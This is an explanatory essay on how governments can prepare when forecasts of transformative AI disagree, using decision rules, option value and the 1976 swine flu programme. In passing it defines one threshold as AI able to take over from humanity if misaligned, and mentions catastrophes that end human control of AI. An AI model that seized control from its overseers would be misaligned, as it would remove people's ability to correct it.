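# How governments can plan when forecasts of transformative AI disagree

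## Why forecasts of transformative AI conflict, and what that means for planners

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the world dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. It does not exist yet, and nobody knows when it will. Well-informed people give dates from the next few years to past the middle of the century, and some doubt that current methods will ever produce it. Meanwhile, governments have to decide what to prepare for and how soon to begin. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is called a timeline. A short timeline puts arrival within about five years, and a long one puts it ten or more years away.

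Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests three possible thresholds: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims diverged from human ones, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses that level because plans that mature after it will probably meet severe disruption. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by what the system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Neither threshold is sharp, and Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that hikers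 see plainly from below, though they cannot say at what step they entered it.

The definition of transformative AI can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 the AI Impacts survey asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their aggregate answer gave even odds by 2047, but put the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, at 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a single definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in products and when it later affects productivity, labour markets or national power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Some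 forecasters give no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his October 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and did not write down what would count.

### Why a single year misleads

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, publishes his whole probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reported for Forethought in 2026 that the most likely single year was 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80 percent interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who hears only "2030" takes it to mean 2029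 to 2031 and misses how wide the range is.

Ord also sorted the distribution by American presidential term. It gave 28 percent to the term that ends in January 2029, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that and 24 percent to everything later. The next term is the likeliest, and a government that planned for it alone would, on these numbers, be wrong about two times in three. (Ord speaks of transformative AI here, although Kokotajlo's milestone describes the ability of a system and not its effects. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.)

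Forecasters' full probability distributions suggest less disagreement than their slogans do. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Some forecasters emphasize that the world could change within a few years, while others say that ten or twenty years is more likely. These claims are compatible, and Ord holds both. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

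### The spread in late 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In October, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, moved his estimate earlier, Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The website Metaculus pools the forecasts of a large community. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on geopolitical questions.

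| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, from Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, from Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI, meaning human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
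| Metaculus, from Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Toby Ord, from Forethought | 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, from Lee | April–May 2026, published in June | AI that beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

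Several of these figures come with qualifications that headlines leave out. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The institute's 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Metaculus needs verifiable criteria, and the ones it uses are easier to meet than most definitions, which makes its date earlier. The AI Impacts answers are three years old.

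Hassabis has acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the matter more seriously. It is also unclear how quickly his predicted dates have moved, because news outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November, according to a second-hand account from Inc. Russia.

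Track records offer limited help in choosing among forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to be wary of the 2050 figure, but it does not establish 2027, because Todd scored forecasts of near-term progress. Accuracy on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI, which no forecaster has a record of predicting because it has not happened.

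### Three disagreements behind the dates

Definitions explain part of the spread. They do not explain all of it: Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data in front of them, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the remainder to three disputes. (Language models drafted most of their text and the human authors checked it, so the review is best read as a map of published positions. It contains no new experiments.)

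Forecasters disagree about whether current methods are enough to produce transformative AI. Today's leading systems are large neural networks, and their performance has improved along fairly regular curves, called "scaling laws", as developers added computing power and data. Optimists argue that these curves have held over several orders of magnitude and that there is no reason in principle for them to stop at any particular size. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, thinks that a system trained to predict the next word lacks a model of the world and the ability to plan, and that providing both requires a different design. A stronger objection is that present systems could not invent their own replacement, so progress would have to wait for a human idea. Developers may also use up the stock of good public text some time between 2026 and 2032, and nobody is sure how far synthetic data can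 replace it.

Sarma and colleagues think that training runs costing $10 billion or more would be the best test, provided that one looks at performance on unfamiliar problems rather than at scores in general. This is hard to do because test questions leak into training data and tests soon stop being informative. Some of the review's own figures are already out of date. Its table of indicators, from early 2026, places the best models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But another chapter of the review records a score of roughly 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and in September 2026 QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated. Those results favour the optimists, though a sceptic can accept them and still ask whether the same systems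 would cope with work that doesn't resemble a test.

How fast AI will spread through the economy is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, so a forecaster can expect AGI soon and its effects late. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help remove the obstacles to its own adoption. The evidence on present tools is mixed. In a 2025 trial by METR, an independent organisation that studies AI safety, experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The AI Futures Project notes that another METR study found a speed-up of between 4 and 20 percent, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Danish data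 showed hardly any effect on the labour market through early 2024. People who expect slow diffusion predicted this, but so did their opponents, who point out that electricity also left no mark on the statistics for decades, so the Danish data cannot show which side is right.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. Some expect the speedup to grow gradually, with each step visible to the outside world before the next. Others expect automated research to pack years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside one laboratory and before it shows up in any product. Still others expect hardware, data or diminishing returns to hold progress back, so that a decade or more could separate the full automation of research from machines far beyond human ability.

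The most important new evidence of 2026 bears on this last dispute. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Human researchers still direct the work. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be unaided. That estimate calls for some caution, because programmers in the earlier trial misjudged even whether AI made them more or less productive.

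Sarma and colleagues had warned that more automation might be needed just to maintain the old pace. At Anthropic, at least, the measured pace has risen. It is unclear how far outsiders can check the explanation for this rise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

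The companies own the data most relevant to the third dispute, and the second may stay open until employers and regulators have dealt with systems far more capable than today's. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the field resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic one, in which practitioners do not yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, further measurements would add to the argument without settling it. This may be too pessimistic about the first dispute, where results have kept coming in. But even if the disputes can be resolved, planners may have to act before they are.

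### How the dates have moved

Governments have acted on such forecasts before. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. Its other reason, that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified, did not depend on the date. The forecast of "at least decades" gave no weight to an earlier arrival, though it may still prove correct, as it would if general AI arrived in 2038, Ord's median.

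Estimates from almost every method then moved earlier. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the AI Impacts survey estimate went from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Cotra's 2020 model, which compares the computing power available for training with estimates of what the brain uses, pointed to about 2050, but analysts who fed it newer data got something near 2030. Sarma and colleagues regard the shared direction as a robust signal and the particular years as weak ones. Even the direction calls for some caution because, as they note, forecasters share social networks and incentives and may err together.

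Late in 2025, some prominent forecasts moved later. Kokotajlo's went from about 2027 to about 2030, and Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, described AGI as a decade off. But in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*.

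METR's findings at Anthropic changed the forecasts more abruptly. Before them, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. Afterwards, everyone in the group expected it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, and admit that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. One can read the revision as a quick response to strong evidence, but the size of the miss also makes it reasonable to ask how much to trust the model's next output. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

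Other evidence from the same month points the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work and finds it far less capable than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. Naam uses little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures of comparable detail. The two sets of evidence cover different companies and use different measures, so both could be accurate. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that the optimistic and pessimistic estimates were converging, but by November the earliest estimates had moved to 2027, while the median in the most recent large expert panel was still 2050.

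### Lead time and warning

Every preparation has a lead time, the interval between starting it and being able to use it. For governments, this is often long. Sarma and colleagues estimate that stronger unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. Research programmes also take years to mature, and computing centres take a long time to procure and build. Keeping informed has a lead time too. The *International AI Safety Report* was planned as an annual assessment, but it needed two interim updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI capabilities were advancing too quickly for a yearly schedule.

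A government can use a probability distribution, but not a single predicted year, to estimate the risk that a measure will come too late and how much a delay would add to that risk. The risk is the probability that transformative AI arrives before the measure is finished. Ord and Kokotajlo disagree about timing, but both of their forecasts can be used this way. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so on his view a five-year project begun today has about a four in five chance of being ready in time. On the distribution that Kokotajlo held when Ord wrote, a programme ready only in January 2033 would have had a 63 percent chance of being too late, which is the sum of the probabilities for the first two presidential terms.

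Waiting for forecasters to agree helps only if they agree early enough. The warning period runs from when the evidence convinces those who have to act until the AI arrives. If a measure takes longer to prepare than the warning lasts, a government has to begin before it is convinced or go without the measure. On the gradual view of AI progress, the warning could last years. On the rapid view it could be very short, and a government that watches only released products would lose part of it. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, were unreleased and had finished training between July and October 2026, and METR published in November. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive two to fourteen months after that publication, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law on unemployment insurance.

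## The argument for preparing for the shorter timeline

The usual argument for preparing for the shorter timeline compares two mistakes. A government that prepares for an early arrival when AI comes late has spent money and effort sooner than it needed to, while one that prepares for a late arrival when AI comes early has nothing ready. If being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon, it makes sense to plan for the earlier plausible date, even for a government that thinks a later one is more likely. This argument can be called "asymmetric preparedness", though that is not the name of an established doctrine.

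Sarma and colleagues set out the argument and the case against it in the strategy chapter of their RAND review. Language models did the primary drafting, so the chapter is better evidence of which arguments are circulating than of how experienced planners weigh them.

The case for giving priority to short timelines is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems may fail where failure is most serious, regulators may contradict one another, and better organised countries may pull ahead. If it does not arrive until 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s has only invested early in evaluation, technical staff and monitoring, all of which it can use anyway. This comparison is somewhat loaded, because it sets the worst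 results of doing too little against the most useful ways of doing too much. A compulsory halt to AI development, for instance, would leave the government with no such assets.

The opposing case begins with the drawbacks that this comparison omits. Resources spent on speculative scenarios are not available for present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply over start-ups that cannot, obstruct open-source developers, and severely limit defensive uses of existing AI tools. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues note that such drawbacks are diffuse and slow to appear, so officials easily give them too little weight compared with a vivid catastrophe.

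Sarma and colleagues respond by looking for low-regret measures, which are worth having whether transformative AI comes early, late or not at all. For governments, they suggest technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. Other measures are timeline-contingent, meaning they are useful only if transformative AI arrives within a certain period. The case for aggressive near-term safety requirements, for example, depends on an early arrival, and the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on a late one. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to state these assumptions openly and revisit them. That is sensible, but governments still need a way to decide when to adopt a measure that would be useful in one future and wasted in another.

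### A rule for starting early

The argument becomes more precise if one writes it as a rule. Start a measure now if

p × H > c

where p is the probability that starting now makes the difference, H is the harm that the measure then averts, and c is the extra cost of starting now instead of later. The break-even probability is c divided by H.

Here p is the probability that the measure would be ready in time if begun now but too late if begun later, which is easy to mistake for the probability that AI arrives soon. If the measure takes L years to prepare and the government is considering a delay of D years, p is the probability that AI arrives between L and L + D years from now. If AI arrives earlier, the measure will be too late either way, and if it arrives later, the government could have waited.

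Suppose a measure takes one presidential term to mature and would avert 10 units of harm, and starting it now instead of a term later costs 1 extra unit. (The costs are invented, and the example counts time in whole terms.) Starting now makes a difference only if transformative AI arrives in the next term. On the distribution Kokotajlo held in early 2026, the chance of that was 35 percent, so the expected gain is 3.5 units and starting now is clearly worthwhile. For a sceptic who puts the chance at 5 percent, the gain is 0.5 units, which does not cover the cost. Ord, whose median is 2038, reaches at least the break-even chance of 10 percent. He puts about a tenth of his probability within three years and a fifth within five, so about a tenth falls between those dates, which are in the next term. Kokotajlo and Ord can therefore support the same measure even though their medians are eight years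 apart.

If the extra cost were 8 units instead of 1, the break-even probability would rise to 80 percent, and neither Kokotajlo nor Ord would give an estimate near that. The argument therefore supports cheap measures even at low probabilities, but it does not support expensive ones merely because an early arrival would be bad.

The argument also gives no reason to start a measure that would mature too late. Someone who is 95 percent sure that AI will arrive during the present term can assign at most a 5 percent chance to its arriving in the next, and so should not begin the four-year measure even at the lower cost. When the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027, it strengthened the case for measures a government can finish in months and weakened the case for programmes that take years. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not mature on the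 shortest credible timelines. They conclude that governments should begin at once and prioritise what they can do quickly.

The measure must also work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and limit how far AI development falls behind schedule, but has to write the rules before learning how productive safety research is. In the paper's numerical scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if it had no protection. Safety researchers would need at least 17.2 months to close that gap, even with all of the company's computing power. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator permits 12 months of delay, for a total of 30. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule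 can satisfy both limits.

Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the percentages only illustrate the logic. The logic also applies to simpler cases. If the measure in the example has only an even chance of working, Kokotajlo's 35 percent falls to 17.5 percent and still passes, while a forecaster who gave the next term exactly 10 percent would fall to 5 percent and fail.

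### If nobody agrees on the probabilities

The rule minimises expected loss, meaning the loss in each outcome weighted by its probability. Under deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, they will not agree on p either. Minimax regret is a rule that does without it. The regret of an action is the difference between the loss it leads to and the smallest loss that was possible in the circumstances. A planner works out the worst regret that each action could produce and picks the action for which it is smallest. With the same numbers as before, the regrets are these:

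| Action | AI arrives this term | AI arrives next term | AI arrives later or never | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, at an extra cost of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, and save 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Start now, at an extra cost of 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and save 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If starting now costs 1 extra unit, the planner starts now, because wasting 1 unit is a smaller regret than suffering 10 units of harm to save 1. If it costs 8 extra units, the planner waits. Minimizing expected loss under Kokotajlo's distribution leads to the same choices. Starting now has an expected loss of 3.8 units for the cheap measure and 10.8 for the expensive one, compared with 6.3 for waiting in either case.

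The agreement is partly luck. In this example minimax regret favours starting whenever the extra cost is below 5, half of the harm averted, so it gives the same advice as the expected-loss rule with p fixed at 50 percent. A planner who follows it will spend 4 units on a measure with a 5 percent chance of mattering but refuse to spend 6 on one with a 90 percent chance. The rule can therefore leave a government exposed to a danger that everyone considers likely, despite its reputation for caution.

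Minimax regret also differs from choosing the best worst case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) uses the worst-case approach to find rules for risky technologies that hold up however their developers learn about the risks. Such rules can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experimentation. In the example, however, the same approach gives a perverse result. The worst outcome of starting now is a loss of 11, if AI arrives this term anyway, and the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 10. A planner who looked only at worst cases would therefore never start, even at the lower cost.

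It seems better to keep the probabilities and ask how much the disagreement about them matters. Suppose credible estimates of p run from 5 to 35 percent. A measure that averts 10 units of harm is then worth starting under every estimate if its extra cost is below 0.5 units, and under none if the cost is above 3.5. Officials need to resolve the disagreement only for measures whose extra cost falls between those two values.

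### Costs that the rule can hide

The cost c should include opportunity cost, which rarely appears in a budget. If the measure's true cost were 4 units rather than 1, because its staff would otherwise have done valuable work elsewhere, break-even would rise to 40 percent and even Kokotajlo's forecast would not justify an early start. The benefits of several measures can also overlap. Ten measures that each avert the same 10 units of harm do not avert 100 units together, because once one has worked, there is less harm left for the others to avert. A long list of cheap precautions can therefore cost more than the harm it averts, even if each precaution would be justified on its own.

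Defenders of early preparation can reply that some measures are worth their cost even without transformative AI. For example, staff who can evaluate future systems can also evaluate the ones on sale today. If the present benefits of such measures cover their cost, c is zero or less, and even the smallest chance of an early arrival justifies them. This makes low-regret measures attractive, but the benefits have to be real, and an agency that wants a larger budget has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

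A more specific worry is that governments will regulate too early. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many scenarios, measures applied after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions. A court assessing an actual injury knows things that a legislator had to guess. This is a reason not to act early on the ordinary harms of AI products, but it is less persuasive for the harms that the asymmetry argument is about. Liability deters a company only if it expects to be around to pay and has assets comparable to the damage, and neither condition holds for a catastrophe that kills millions of people or ends human control of AI. For the many kinds of harm between a defective product and a disaster, governments still face the dilemma that *Radical Optionality* describes, between locking in poor rules and missing the chance to make any.

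Sarma and colleagues also report the criticism that appeals to catastrophic tail risks can justify almost any spending. Simple arithmetic supports this. If H is a million units, a measure that costs 1 unit is justified at a probability of one in a million, and nobody can tell such a probability from one a hundred times smaller. Minimax regret is worse, since it ignores probability and would justify any cost up to half a million units. Calling the harm irreversible does not help much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein complains that the term is poorly defined, and points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way.

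Part of the charge can be answered. The H in the rule is the harm that a particular measure averts, not the size of the whole catastrophe, so the measure's advocates should be able to explain how having it ready by a given date would change the outcome. They should also consider whether the measure could cause a catastrophe. A regulation might do so if it left advanced AI in the hands of two or three companies, or kept defensive tools from hospitals and power stations. If acting and not acting both carry a small chance of catastrophe, the size of the stakes no longer favours acting. But where no one can estimate p even roughly, the charge stands and the rule is of no use.

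### Option value and the case for waiting

A government that waits may learn more before it decides, and the value of keeping a choice open until then is called option value. Economists first developed the idea for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, show that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs is generally a reason to place some restriction on it.

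The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the reasoning with a forest of unknown value that its owner can keep or clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, so an owner who clears the forest now cannot change course later, but one who keeps it for now can decide after learning its value. Keeping it is then worth 320 in total if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while clearing it at that point is worth 140 either way. At even odds, an owner who has promised to keep the forest for good can expect 190, and one who waits to decide can expect 230.

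The option value is E[max B] − max E[B], where B is the benefit of each available choice. E[max B] is the expected benefit of choosing after the facts are known, and max E[B] is the highest expected benefit of choosing now. The difference is never negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that it equals the value of postponing an investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had analysed for firms. This equivalence matters for AI because the theory can support either side. Option value favours holding back a dangerous technology if releasing it is the irreversible step, but it favours holding back a precaution if the irreversible step is spending money on a precaution that has no other use.

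The best-known application to AI concerns the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that brings faster growth but may prove harmful. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A planner should let a sector adopt the technology when the extra output it yields today exceeds

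μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with it)

where μ is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not go back. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls, and more sectors should adopt. The best path is therefore gradual, and it usually speeds up only when society is fairly sure that it is safe. More surprisingly, if damages are large, a technology with faster growth calls for slower adoption. The damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and a short delay costs little when the benefits stretch far into the future.

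Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people learn what AI does mostly by using it, slow adoption teaches them less and the case for it weakens. Even if the assumption holds, the argument supports waiting to adopt AI, not waiting to regulate it. They find that a regulator that cannot tailor taxes to each sector can still improve matters by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, which requires someone to have prepared the rules.

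An argument for delaying preparation has to rest on the investment version of the theory, and its strength depends on when the information arrives. Suppose, generously to the advocate of waiting, that a government considering the measure that averts 10 units will know the exact date of AI's arrival after one year. Waiting that year makes the measure late for a quarter of next-term arrivals. If the probability of a next-term arrival is 35 percent and the extra cost is 1, starting now is worth 2.5 units on balance and waiting is worth about 2.4. If the extra cost is 4, starting now loses half a unit, while waiting is worth about 1.6 because the government spends the 4 only if the measure will be both needed and ready in time. If the information came only after the last useful starting date, waiting would be worth nothing at either cost.

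The OECD states that there is nothing to gain from delay if waiting cannot resolve the ignorance. It also observes that climate policy involves a tradeoff between two irreversible losses, the money spent on control and the damage to the climate if control is neglected. Gan finds a similar tension in AI safety, where later research may be more productive but a late pause cannot undo the risk that people have already faced.

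It is unclear how large option value is in practice. One of the few attempts to measure it, for forests in Costa Rica, found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For AI, this suggests a careful estimate of H and c would usually improve a decision more than a refined theory of waiting.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

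The United States once acted on the asymmetry argument and was wrong about the danger. Early in 1976, an influenza-like illness affected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them, according to the CDC's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. An expert committee concluded that a pandemic was possible but that no one could tell whether it would come. A memo to the health secretary, quoted in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), recommended vaccinating the whole population, on the grounds that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

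Lead time made the decision urgent. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as was customary, they could not resume production for several months. The government went ahead, and the first injections came about seven and a half months after laboratories identified the virus. Over ten weeks, 45 million people received the vaccine.

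The pandemic never came. *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, a draft annex to a later federal pandemic plan, lists 532 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can be fatal, and 32 deaths by the time officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Vaccination did not necessarily cause all of these, since the syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people, but a comparison of the two groups suggested that the vaccine had raised the risk. The programme's budget was $137 million, about $3 for each person vaccinated, which was cheap compared with a pandemic. The illness and the damage to public trust were more serious, but the memo's comparison had included only "expenditures".

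The government had also treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Making it had a long lead time and a modest cost. Injecting it exposed tens of millions of people to a small risk, and could wait for some sign that the virus was spreading. One member of the expert committee proposed making the vaccine and stockpiling it. Officials refused because a mass campaign takes time to organise and protection would have come late. This objection was serious, since ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of the population. But it does not explain why officials stuck to the plan after surveillance had found no swine flu circulating in the Southern Hemisphere during its winter. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978), listed among its failings a "premature commitment to deciding more than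 had to be decided".

Sencer and Millar still defend the programme, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. They are hardly neutral, since David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control in 1976 and lost his post soon after the suspension. But they are right that a precaution can prove unnecessary without having been a mistake. Given what was known in March 1976, ordering the vaccine satisfies the rule under almost any reasonable estimates. Giving it to healthy people in October, after months without a new outbreak, is much harder to justify.

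### Different timing for different policies

Sarma and colleagues divide government policy into three domains and give each its own timing.

Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. A system that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if the company never sells it, so evaluators need access to it before release and the skills to test it. Sarma and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that being surprised by a dangerous capability does far more harm than building an evaluation team too soon. The argument is stronger for security than for the other two domains, because H is large and c is small, at least for evaluation. It does not necessarily justify every security measure. A ban on releasing model weights, for instance, has a much higher c.

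Research and computing centres have long lead times, so a government that starts and stops them as forecasts change wastes money and loses ground. This is a good reason not to react to every new forecast, but a less convincing one for ignoring timelines altogether, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for innovation policy. A ten-year training scheme is of little use if AI can do the trainees' work three years from now. Public funding for AI research may also make transformative AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare security measures. Sarma and colleagues observe elsewhere in their review that optimistic forecasts attract funding and may speed up development, but they do not apply this to innovation policy.

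Governments should base economic help on measured job losses, wages and productivity instead of forecasts, though Sarma and colleagues are wary of making any such response automatic. This approach works if disruption unfolds over years. If AI quickly automates a wide range of office work, retraining may not help, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to build the means to respond beforehand, including the fiscal room for larger unemployment benefits, and to hold back only the payments until displacement shows up in the data.

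## Dividing effort between short and long timelines

A government that applies the break-even rule to one measure at a time may find that more measures pass than it can afford. It then has to decide how to divide its budget between preparing for transformative AI to arrive in three years and preparing for it to arrive in fifteen. Planning only for the most likely date is the simplest method, but it is usually a mistake.

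### Ord's advice to ministers

Toby Ord, whose own forecast runs from a few years to a century, worries that some ministers will respond to such a wide range by choosing whichever credible date suits them. In his Forethought essay, he compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. He also worries that other ministers will wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks this is very unlikely to happen before the events themselves, when only crude and hurried responses will still be possible, so waiting in effect means choosing those responses.

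He develops the volcano example in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Earthworks that divert lava take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within the year. But if it stays quiet for ten years, a town with nothing except an evacuation plan will have wasted the time in which it could have built the earthworks. The mayor should therefore start on both. (The mayor has an easier problem than most ministers, since an evacuation plan is cheap and hardly competes with the earthworks for money.)

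Ord thinks governments give far too little weight to an early arrival of transformative AI. He advises them to hedge by giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. Better forecasts may not be enough to make governments do this. Wiblin observes in the same interview that some officials already accept short or broad timelines, but this has had almost no effect on what their governments do.

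Ord has the opposite worry about people who already specialise in AI risk. He thinks they may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on AI arriving early, though he admits that it is hard to know the full range of their work. A commenter on the online copy of the Forethought essay disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than controlling AI assumes there will be years in which to apply the results, and that hardly any of it explains how those problems would be solved if AI came soon. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that someone analyse where the effort goes, which would help to settle the disagreement.

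Planning for a late arrival also means planning for a different world. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the same American president and much the same companies and technology. By 2035 the leading companies may have collapsed, unemployment may have reached double figures, and voters may want rules that no legislature would pass today. Plans for 2035 should therefore depend less on the firms and politicians that matter now. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives the example of whether Europe should build an alternative to American AI. Ord sees no point in trying if transformative AI is two years away, but building an alternative could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

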